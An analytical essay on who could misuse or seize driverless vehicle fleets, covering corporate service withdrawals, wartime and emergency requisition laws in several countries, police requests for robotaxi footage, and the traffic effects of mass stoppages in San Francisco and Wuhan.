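Companies have already affected a war by using remote control or refusing to provide a service. Three often-cited cases all involve Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the evidence for them varies widely.

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. The John Deere harvesters among them ended up in Chechnya, but CNN reported that the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. This probably happened, but CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, and it is unclear whether the dealer or Deere sent the command. The lock was also in the interest of the dealer who had lost the machines, so the case shows that machines can be disabled remotely but does not show a company using that control for leverage.

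Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a more troubling case because Ukraine's army relied on it. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces asked SpaceX to provide coverage off Crimea so they could guide explosive sea drones to Russian warships there. Musk has confirmed that he refused, and wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage, but then issued a correction saying the coverage had not been on.

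In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident, citing three people familiar with the order. It said Musk had told engineers to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and that troops lost their communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. The account is credible but unconfirmed. SpaceX has acknowledged a different restriction. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in February 2023 that the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

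The Cybertruck story has the least support. Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, showed off a Cybertruck in August 2024 and said it was a gift from Musk, which Musk denied. In September Kadyrov claimed that Musk had switched it off remotely after Kadyrov sent it to the front. Neither Tesla nor Musk confirmed this, and Kadyrov offered no evidence to rule out an ordinary breakdown.

Of the three cases, only Starlink shows a private owner making a decision of military importance against the wishes of people who depended on the service. SpaceX did this by withholding the service. No company in these cases sent a machine anywhere or made it do anything.

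### What a civilian fleet lacks

Robotaxis would be a poor tool for an owner who wanted to use force. They carry no weapons, and making them hit people would require new driving software, which engineers would have to write and others approve. Delivery drones are also poorly suited, because they carry small parcels and usually return to base after each delivery.

A fleet also depends on depots that its opponents can reach. Waymo's cars in California cover about 170 miles a day, and its Jaguars had an official range of less than 250 miles when new, so most would need charging within a day or two. Depot workers plug in, clean and repair the cars, and they could walk out. A city could also block the gates or have the electricity disconnected. This limit may weaken, because Tesla designed the Cybercab to charge without a plug and hopes that robots will eventually take over most physical work.

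Engineers may refuse too. In 2018 thousands of employees at Google, Waymo's sister company, signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Staff therefore have some influence over a company's decisions, but less when the company is willing to lose them. They would also need to know what a command was for, and an instruction to send 200 cars to one district might look like preparation for a concert.

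Finally, police can block or tow the cars. In early 2022, truckers protesting against Canada's pandemic rules occupied the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks, and the police struggled to find towing companies willing to move the lorries. Empty robotaxis would be easier to remove because they are much lighter and have nobody inside to resist. If 50 tow trucks each removed two cars an hour, they could clear 1,200 cars, roughly Waymo's whole fleet in and around San Francisco, in 12 hours. An owner could cause serious disruption in that time but could not keep a city blocked.

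### Withdrawing a service

An owner who merely refuses to run the fleet avoids nearly all of these limits. The cars stay at the depot, so the police have nothing to tow, and no engineer has to write harmful software. Closing a taxi service is also legal in most places.

Ride-hailing companies have used this kind of leverage. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal backed by Uber and Lyft that would have exempted their drivers from fingerprint checks. Both companies suspended service in the city within two days. They returned a year later, after the state legislature had replaced Austin's rules with looser statewide ones. In 2024, both threatened to leave Minneapolis over a minimum pay rate for drivers, and stayed after Minnesota's legislature set a lower rate.

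These companies relied on human drivers, so the tactic does not require automation. Austin coped fairly well because the drivers and their cars were still there, and several smaller companies quickly signed them up. A robotaxi company that left would take its cars or lock them away. A competitor would have to bring in its own, and might need months to test them on local streets and obtain permits.

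No city yet depends on robotaxis enough to give their owner much leverage. Waymo's 1,200 cars around San Francisco provide about 24,000 rides a day, at about 20 rides each, while the city's buses and trams carry about half a million passengers on a weekday. Most of Waymo's riders could also take a taxi, an Uber or a bus. The leverage would grow if robotaxis drove the other taxi companies out of business or a city cut its bus routes because people had stopped using them.

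A rich owner could afford to keep a service closed for a long time. If the average fare is about $20, closing the San Francisco service would cost Waymo roughly half a million dollars a day in fares. Alphabet, Waymo's owner, makes more than $100 billion a year in profit. A smaller company that had borrowed heavily to buy its cars could not hold out as long.

A freight fleet would give its owner far more power than a taxi fleet, as lorry drivers have shown. In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and hauliers, angry about fuel tax, blockaded refineries and fuel depots. Within about a week most of the country's petrol stations had run dry and hospitals were cancelling operations. The protesters went home without an immediate concession, but the government announced cuts to fuel and vehicle taxes two months later.

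Such pressure from truck owners helped make Chile ungovernable in the early 1970s, but the owners could not take power themselves. They struck for almost a month in October 1972, and President Salvador Allende brought military commanders into the cabinet to help end the dispute. Another long strike was under way when the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973.

The owner of a driverless freight fleet could stop it with one decision and keep it stopped, whereas a strike requires thousands of people to agree and to go without pay, and it weakens as they return to work. Forethought expects AI to weaken strikes in general, and driverless trucks would similarly shift bargaining power from drivers to whoever controls the software. No company is close to having this power, since driverless trucks still carry a tiny share of freight. The danger would come from one company carrying most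 of a region's food or fuel, and would be much smaller if several companies with separate software shared the work.

A government facing a drivers' strike can also have soldiers drive the vehicles, as Britain prepared to do with fuel tankers in 2000. But soldiers couldn't drive a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, or a truck built without a cab. To run those, officials would need the company's software and somebody able to operate it.

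## The state-power view: governments could take or direct a fleet

A government can gain the use of a fleet without buying the company or hacking its servers. Most countries have laws that let the government take private transport in an emergency, and lawmakers wrote nearly all of them for vehicles with drivers. Officials who plan for wars and disasters consider these powers essential. Civil libertarians worry that a government could use these powers, or an ordinary police request, against passengers and passersby.

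### Why officials want the power

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, about 100,000 residents had no car, and hundreds of buses stood unused in the water. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, ordered officials to commandeer school buses from elsewhere in the state, but some drivers had heard reports of violence and refused to go. Driverless vehicles would have gone anyway, which would also be an advantage in an epidemic or a chemical leak. However, a robotaxi seats only three or four passengers and should not drive into deep water.

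Governments have taken private transport in wartime for more than a century. In September 1914, with the German army close to Paris, the city's military governor sent about 600 taxis to carry soldiers towards the river Marne. They moved between 4,000 and 6,000 men, a small part of the French force, and the government paid 27 per cent of the metered fares. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took over America's railways, which had become too congested to move war supplies, and the government kept them until March 1920.

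In both cases, the government got the workers along with the vehicles. Paris taxi drivers drove their own cabs to the front, and nearly two million railway workers kept working under federal managers, soon for higher pay.

### Drivers who refused

Civil libertarians can point to cases where a driver's refusal protected the public. In May 2020 police in Brooklyn tried to use a city bus to carry people they had arrested at a protest over the killing of George Floyd. The driver walked away from the bus, and the drivers' union backed the decision. The union had sued over the same practice in 2011, after police ordered drivers to transport Occupy Wall Street protesters, but a federal judge declined to stop it.

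A robotaxi has no driver who could refuse to take part, so the private-power argument about accomplices applies to governments as well as owners. But a single driver's refusal rarely prevents anything, because the police could still use their own van.

### What American law allows

Wilson took the railways under a clause in the act of 29 August 1916 that is still law. It now appears in the U.S. Code as *Control of transportation systems in time of war*, with a revision note tracing it to that act. It allows the president, acting through the Secretary of Defense, to take control of "all or part of any system of transportation". The president may use the system to move troops and equipment or for anything else "related to the emergency", and may exclude other traffic as far as necessary.

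Those words suit a robotaxi fleet well, because a "system" plausibly includes the depots, servers and software as well as the cars. The main limit is that the power applies only "in time of war", and Congress last declared war in 1942. President Harry Truman used the 1916 act to take over the railways during a labour dispute in August 1950, when the United States was fighting an undeclared war in Korea and had not formally ended its wars with Germany and Japan. A president today could not rely on a declared war that had yet to formally end, and would have to argue that an undeclared conflict counts as a time of war.

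Truman went further in April 1952 and ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop them. No statute authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what has become the usual test, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when Congress has decided otherwise. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize strike-bound industries but did not grant it. Congress has granted a power over transport specifically for wartime, which would count against a president who seized a robotaxi fleet in peacetime.

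The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a milder power, which is to require a company to accept its orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The act's definition of services includes moving people and goods by every kind of civil transport, and its definition of national defence extends to disaster response. The act also allowed the government to requisition property until 1953, when Congress let that part expire. Most of the remaining powers will also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

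The act's power to demand priority does not cover contracts of employment, an exception that matters more for a driverless fleet than for a factory. The government can order a company to provide rides, but it cannot use that power to make a particular engineer work. It is also unclear whether an order could make a company change its product. That question came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use of its AI models. The Pentagon chose a different penalty at the time.

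The United States can also arrange help in advance. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies and in return qualify for the military's peacetime business. The government has called on them for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In 2021 it used 18 airliners from six companies to carry evacuees onward from safer airports after military aircraft had flown them out of Kabul.

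A similar contract for robotaxis would have clear advantages, because the operator would keep running its own fleet and the two sides could agree in advance what the cars may do and who can order it. For example, a contract could allow evacuations but not the transport of prisoners. But it would also give the government a tested way to direct a fleet, and the public would need to see the terms to know the limits of that power.

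### China, Britain and Singapore

China's laws give the state much broader powers over vehicles and people. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered mobilisation. Every organisation and individual must accept this, and the state owes compensation afterwards. The state can also require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to do support work, with some exemptions. Regulations from 2003 on civilian transport cover vehicles and the related equipment, facilities and staff, and apply in wartime and in special peacetime circumstances.

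That makes them much better suited to a driverless fleet than the American wartime clause, though their drafters can hardly have had one in mind. The National Defence Transport Law, in force since 2017, also has large transport companies organise support units before any war and lets the state build military requirements into some new civilian vehicles and ships. A robotaxi's dispatching software could in principle be built to such requirements, but there is no public evidence that Beijing has asked for this. If it did, a Chinese operator would find the request as hard to refuse as a Chinese vehicle maker would.

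Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can take property only after making emergency regulations, which can provide for requisitioning or confiscating it "with or without compensation". They can make these regulations only if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them, and they last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

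The regulations can also require a person or company to perform a function, so British ministers could probably order a robotaxi operator to keep its service running. But the regulations cannot ban a strike, so the operator's depot workers and remote staff could still lawfully stop work. Ministers did not use these powers even during the covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new act of Parliament.

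Singapore's Requisition of Resources Act lets the armed forces take civilian vehicles, vessels and aircraft, and they regularly practise doing so. Owners of lorries and buses receive a notice, bring the vehicles to a collection point for inspection, and later get them back along with a payment.

This procedure would be an inadequate test for driverless cars. Two Singaporean transport companies, Grab and ComfortDelGro, have been introducing driverless cars in the Punggol district with software from the Chinese developers WeRide and Pony.ai. Grab and ComfortDelGro could deliver the cars on time, but the cars would still depend on the developers to drive themselves. A useful rehearsal would also have to check whether the fleet could run for several days without the developers' help.

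### What a government would still need

A car with a steering wheel is partly an exception, because a person can drive it. An empty Waymo blocked emergency crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it by hand, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). Anyone who seized such cars would have ordinary electric vehicles that each needed a driver. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it could not be driven this way.

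Police in Phoenix had to rely on the company instead. One Friday night in November 2026, a Waymo drove through crime scene tape into a closed junction, and Waymo's support staff guided it out remotely (Christiansen, 2026, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix days after freeway*).

To run a whole driverless fleet, officials would need the dispatching system, the detailed maps, the remote assistants and the people who charge and clean the cars. After a few weeks they would probably also need someone to approve and sign a software update. The government could seize the servers and even the device that holds the signing key, but that would not give it people who understood the system. It would therefore need both the property and compelled assistance, which is a legal order that makes the company do something.

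The All Writs Act of 1789 gives American courts some power to order companies to help the government. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that required a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court added that such orders may not impose unreasonable burdens, and noted that the work took little effort and did not disrupt the company's operations.

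The FBI asked for much more in 2016, when it wanted Apple to write and sign special software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request after it found another way into the phone. In a separate case, a magistrate judge in New York had ruled that the All Writs Act did not allow such orders. An order to sign new driving software for 4,000 cars would raise the same unsettled question, and a mistake would have far more serious consequences.

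### The car that could listen

The closest American precedent on forcing a vehicle company to help the government is *The Company v. United States*, which a federal appeals court in San Francisco decided in 2003. *In re* (Berzon and Tallman, 2003) contains the majority's reasons and the dissent. The unnamed company ran an emergency and roadside assistance service for luxury cars. If a customer reported a car stolen, the company could put the car's system into a recovery mode that opened a phone line and let its staff listen to the people inside without their knowledge.

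The FBI realised it could use this to listen to suspects. A court in Nevada ordered the company to help. The company complied with the first 30-day order but resisted the next. After losing in the lower court, it obeyed the later orders while it appealed.

All three appeal judges agreed that the wiretap law could require the company to help. Judge Marsha Berzon, writing for the majority, reasoned that the company provided its customers with a communication service, even though another firm owned the mobile network. She also found that the company was an "other person" under the law, which she took to mean someone who provides a service to the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception.

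The company still won, by two votes to one. The law requires an interception to cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and Berzon held that the recovery mode failed this test because it shut the service down completely. A driver who crashed or pressed the emergency button would only have sent a tone down a line that the FBI might not have been monitoring.

Judge Richard Tallman replied that a minimum is the least possible amount, however large. The company had used the only method available, and nobody had shown that the people in the car tried to use the service while the FBI was listening. Tallman's reading fits the dictionary better, but it would allow any amount of disruption if the system's design left no less disruptive method. Berzon's reading gives the phrase some effect in those cases.

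The ruling protected the customer's service more than the customer's privacy. Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) cited a New York Times report that the decision left police ample room to wiretap such systems. A company whose cars could transmit sound without losing other functions would have had no defence on this point. Berzon noted that the company could perhaps redesign its system that way, but that the wiretap law did not require it to. Telephone companies, by contrast, must build their networks so that police can tap them.

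A robotaxi company might not count as a communication provider, because it sells rides and Berzon distinguished businesses for which communication is only incidental, such as a drive-through restaurant with an intercom. But it would very probably count as an "other person", since it serves the passenger and controls the microphones.

According to its privacy policy, Waymo records video during trips but records sound only during calls to its support staff or when a rider turns the microphones on. Switching the microphones on for the FBI would not stop the ride, so the argument that won in 2003, that a tap interfered with the service, would probably fail unless the tap also blocked the passenger's calls for help. Waymo's better argument would be that its cars have no function for listening secretly and that it has no duty to build one, though it is not publicly known whether the cars have such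 a function.

The decision binds federal courts only in the western states, which include California and Arizona but not Texas. It leaves open the use of silent video, which the wiretap law does not cover, although appeals courts have applied most of that law's safeguards to hidden cameras in private places. Because the case concerned only listening, it also does not settle whether a court could order a company to lock a suspect in a vehicle and drive them to a police station.

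### The same request under three kinds of authority

Suppose an official asks Waymo to use 300 of its cars around San Francisco for three days to carry people and supplies between addresses the official chooses. Waymo's own staff would run the cars. At about 20 rides per car per day and $20 a ride, Waymo would lose roughly $360,000 in fares.

**In a declared war**, the request comes from the Secretary of Defense, and Waymo would almost certainly have to give up the cars. The wartime transport clause covers all or part of a transport system and permits this use. The Constitution requires just compensation, so any lawsuit would probably be about how much the government owes. The clause is less clear about staff. It allows the government to control the system, but employees could still resign, and the government might have to offer them money to stay, as it did on the railways.

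**In a national emergency without a war**, such as after an earthquake, the same clause does not apply. Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president only the powers that other statutes provide, and a seizure without a statute would conflict with the ruling in the steel case. The Transportation Department could instead place a priority order for the rides under the Defense Production Act. Waymo would find this hard to reject because it sells rides, and companies can usually turn down such an order only if they do not supply the service or the customer won't meet their normal terms. Waymo would keep control of the fleet and receive its normal price.

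Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Alphabet's executives would care much more about prison, or a court order, than about the fine. A demand for direct access to the dispatching system would be harder to justify, because Waymo does not sell such access.

California's governor could ask for more than the president could. The state's Emergency Services Act lets the governor commandeer "any private property or personnel" needed in a state of emergency, at a reasonable price. Texas law gives its governor a similar power over property but does not mention personnel, so on paper both states could take a robotaxi fleet's cars and equipment, but only California could also take its engineers. How far California could force engineers to work is doubtful, since the Constitution bans involuntary servitude and most of the software staff could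 leave the state.

A president who only wanted to stop the cars might instead try to shut down their mobile network under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. That section allows the president to close radio stations in a national emergency, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers modern mobile networks. Even if it does, a shutdown would also cut off everyone else who relied on the same network.

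**On an ordinary weekend**, San Francisco's police would have no general power to take the 300 cars to help manage a large demonstration. A search warrant lets police search for and seize evidence, but not run a transport service, and in 2019 California repealed a law that made it a crime to refuse to help an officer. Police can close streets and tow cars, and in some places officials can order robotaxis out of an emergency area, but these powers don't let them use the fleet for their own purposes.

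They could still ask, and Waymo could agree. The company might want good relations with a city that can make its operations difficult, and there would be no emergency declaration or court order to leave a public record. The authority with the weakest legal power might therefore get the cars with the least scrutiny. This is not known to have happened with a fleet, but operators do help police with single cars without a court order.

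In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police because two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour. Officers, who had heard that someone was firing a gun, carried out a high-risk stop. The police said the teenagers had been free to get out before officers arrived. A taxi driver might well have done the same, but a company can apply one rule to every car it runs, and passengers do not know what will trigger it.

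### How police obtain footage

Police already regularly use video from robotaxis in investigations. San Francisco police told officers in a training document that driverless cars could be a useful source of video, according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*.

Typically, a detective notices a robotaxi in another camera's recording, or knows that robotaxis are common in the area, and applies for a warrant. Once a judge signs it, the company searches its recordings. Waymo blurs faces and number plates before handing recordings over. Two San Francisco warrants mentioned this practice and requested an accurate copy, apparently to obtain unblurred recordings.

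The only available count of warrants for robotaxi footage is old. The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), a Bloomberg story, found nine for Waymo's footage in San Francisco and the Phoenix area and one for that of Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, and noted that courts might have sealed others. Waymo's fleet has grown severalfold since then, so the number is probably much higher now. According to NPR, Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed something in over 80 per cent of them. That total covers all Google services in all countries, with no separate figure for Waymo, so it is of almost no use for estimating requests for robotaxi data.

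Some warrants cover any car that was near an incident rather than a particular one. Police in Chandler, Arizona, asked Waymo to search its database for any vehicle that had been near a collision when it happened, and to preserve the video. Phoenix New Times reported that one car had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's. Such requests turn the fleet into a camera network that police can search after the event, much as they use warrants to learn from companies which phones were near a crime.

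Waymo's 1,200 cars in and around San Francisco drive about 200,000 miles a day. If half of those miles are on the city's roughly 1,000 miles of streets, a Waymo passes an average point about 100 times a day, or about once every 15 minutes. The rate varies widely between busy and quiet streets. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg that police will always seek data from a company that collects so much of it.

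The footage often lacks what the police are looking for. In the murder case behind one of the San Francisco warrants, detectives asked for hours of video, but Waymo had not filmed the suspect's car. Footage can also help clear people. A teenager in Mesa, Arizona, reported that a man had tried to force her into his vehicle while she was getting into a Waymo, but the recording contradicted her account and the detective closed the case.

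Delay is another obstacle. A thief took clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio in 2026 and left in a Waymo. By the time police served a warrant in April, Waymo had deleted the interior video and blurred the exterior video, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. The booking may not have helped police either, because the thief had almost certainly used a stolen phone or a disposable account, according to Popular Science's *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*.

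The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes police reports from around Phoenix in which officers asked for video of drivers who had hit a Waymo and fled, but never received it. Waymo was the victim in these cases and could have helped itself by cooperating, but it said it generally requires a warrant or court order. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, suspects that companies also fear their footage would reveal cars braking for things that aren't there, but she offered no evidence.

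These cases suggest that Waymo doesn't give police everything they ask for. They fit a statement by its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, quoted in Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*, that the company will challenge or reject requests without a valid legal basis.

### The Los Angeles protests of June 2025

Fear of police access to robotaxi cameras became a national story during protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles. TIME (2025) reported that on the weekend of 7–8 June 2025, a group of protesters broke the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tyres and set them on fire. Waymo said the violence had damaged at least six of its cars (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). The company suspended service downtown.

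Critics said that the cars were watching the protesters for the police. An activist from Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against robotaxis, called them "drones on the ground" in Gazetteer's *The robotaxis are scared*. The critics had reason to suspect this, because two months earlier the Los Angeles police had published a Waymo recording to find a driver who had hit a pedestrian, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The clip was still labeled as Waymo's confidential commercial information.

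A year later, NPR found no evidence that police had used Waymo's video to identify protesters. Police may still have requested it, since a sealed warrant would leave little public trace. The protesters were right that the cars recorded their surroundings, and police could easily have obtained a warrant for footage of people burning cars, though blurred faces would have made it less useful.

Waymo chose to blur faces, delete recordings early and insist on a warrant. American law generally lets a company give police its own video of a public street without a warrant, so Waymo could drop these protections by changing its policy. A court could also order Waymo to keep recordings it would otherwise delete, as the Chandler warrant did.

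## How much harm a misdirected fleet could do

The five views differ on who might misdirect a fleet, but the harm would depend mostly on what the vehicles did. There is far more evidence about halting vehicles than about using them for surveillance, transport or injury, because two large fleets have already stopped by accident and physicists have modelled a much bigger stoppage. Police requests for footage show that a fleet can help watch people. No one is publicly known to have diverted a robotaxi fleet to carry people or goods, or to have used one to injure someone on purpose, so estimates of those harms have to start from what the vehicles can physically do.

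### When stopped cars close a road

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated what would happen if a hacker disabled many connected cars at the same time. They stopped cars at random on a three-lane road and let the others steer round them. Traffic either kept moving at a much lower rate or stopped completely, with little in between. The outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on how busy the road was.

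The reason is geometric. Drivers can get past one stopped car by using the next lane. A road closes when stopped cars line up across all its lanes, so close together that nobody can weave between them. For two cars in neighbouring lanes, the researchers set that distance at 14 metres between their centres, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. The chance that a road closes is then:

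*P* = 1 − [1 − *q*^(*ℓ* − 1)]^(*n*^*ℓ*), where *q* = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*)

Here *L* is the length of the road, *s* is the 14 metres, *ℓ* is the number of lanes and *n* is the number of stopped cars in each lane. The quantity *q* is the chance that two cars at random positions in neighbouring lanes are close enough to block both lanes.

If six cars stop in each lane of a two-lane road one kilometre long, each car in one lane can pair with any of the six in the other, which makes 36 pairs. The chance that a given pair blocks the road, *q*, is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8 per cent. The chance that no pair blocks it is 0.972³⁶, or about 36 per cent, so the road closes with a probability of about 64 per cent. The paper gives roughly 60 per cent. Six cars per kilometre is less than a twentieth of what fits in a lane of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

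The chance of closure depends heavily on the number of stopped cars per lane and the number of lanes. With three stopped cars per lane instead of six, there are only nine pairs and the chance falls to 22 per cent. With six per lane and three lanes instead of two, it is about 15 per cent.

The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan and checked which junctions were still connected. Fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars had little effect on the city as a whole, although in one run that number blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads in a single neighbourhood. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into pieces, and many junctions lost their route to a hospital or fire station. Above about 20 per kilometre, almost every road was blocked.

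Manhattan has roughly 500 miles of streets. If they average two or three lanes, roughly 20,000 to 30,000 stopped cars would be needed to break up the network. No robotaxi fleet is close to that size. San Francisco has about twice the length of streets, so even if each street had only two lanes, all 1,200 Waymo cars in and around the city would average about 0.4 per kilometre of lane. Waymo hopes to run 20,000 cars across the whole country by the end of 2027, which would average about six per kilometre of lane if all of them were in San Francisco.

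Ordinary carmakers are much closer to the threshold. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues put the chance of city-wide disruption above 40 per cent if all of one maker's cars stopped during rush hour in Manhattan, and above 95 per cent if two makers' cars did. Their model therefore gives more reason to worry about carmakers' connections to human-driven cars than about robotaxis.

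The formula matched the researchers' simulations and the recorded positions of real American drivers very closely, but there has never been an attack to compare it with. It assumes that cars stop at random places and stay there, without pulling over or being towed. These assumptions exaggerate the harm from a fleet whose cars can still move. The formula also treats every single-lane road as closed as soon as the density of stopped cars rises above zero, which is too pessimistic for a small stoppage.

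Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It leaves out junctions and counts only roads that are completely blocked, but a few stopped cars can cause a long queue on a road that is still open. When the researchers simulated traffic on a street grid, they found such queues well below the threshold. The two real stoppages produced queues of this kind.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

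A substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo had between 800 and 1,000 cars in its fleet there. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission in a filing that 829 of them spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m.

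Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, staff took longer to reply, and some cars sat at junctions until they did.

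A queue like this grows quickly even when the overload is small. Suppose staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 came in. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next one would wait 15 minutes for a reply. The backlog has a limit because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests, but the waiting cars obstruct traffic.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. By 11 p.m. the cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. Many cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was counting stops rather than cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA also reported that people had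 to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The best account of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after it encountered a disabled Waymo, though the filing does not record what happened to the patient. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo out of the way so that more crews could get in.

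Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5.46 p.m., and sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The co-chief executive told him at 8.24 p.m. that every location was clear and that the cars had cleared before seven, but the city's reports of stuck cars peaked between six and eight.

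Three known cases are a small share of the 801 calls that the fire department received in 24 hours. The true number is probably higher, because crews were too busy to report every case. The city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. But a blackout on that scale would have jammed the streets anyway, and SFMTA accepts that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

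At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, SFCTA reports, and the company has kept the duration and location of each stop confidential. The total of 1,593 means little without the durations, because a two-minute stop is a nuisance but a 40-minute one can be fatal to somebody in an ambulance. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not discuss the network or explain why the surge came at five o'clock, hours after the first lights failed. That was about sunset, so poorer visibility may have lowered the confidence of the cars' detection systems.

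William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that the cars would have cleared the junctions if they had not needed a person's confirmation. Waymo staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests triggers an alert.

Those changes deal with one cause of stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company again paused service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). SFMTA is most worried about a major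 earthquake, when a larger fleet might face blocked roads, fires and a failed network all at once.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan was closer to what a deliberate halt might look like, because the cars stopped while the streets were working normally. Police received the first calls at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin Global. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer said at least 100 Apollo Go cars had stopped, and that police blamed a "system failure". Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

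Passengers' experiences varied widely. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes one whose car stopped on an elevated ring road and whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after half an hour a recorded message gave a network problem as the cause. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed in the car because fast traffic was passing outside. According to 金融科技日报, another passenger pressed the SOS button after ten minutes, reached a member of staff in under 20 seconds and walked away.

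Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the back end than had a driving software fault. Zhu added that they should have been able to pull over, as Waymo says its own cars do when they lose their connection. If Zhu is right about the cause, whether a car parked at the kerb or stood in a fast lane depended on a decision that Baidu's engineers had made long before.

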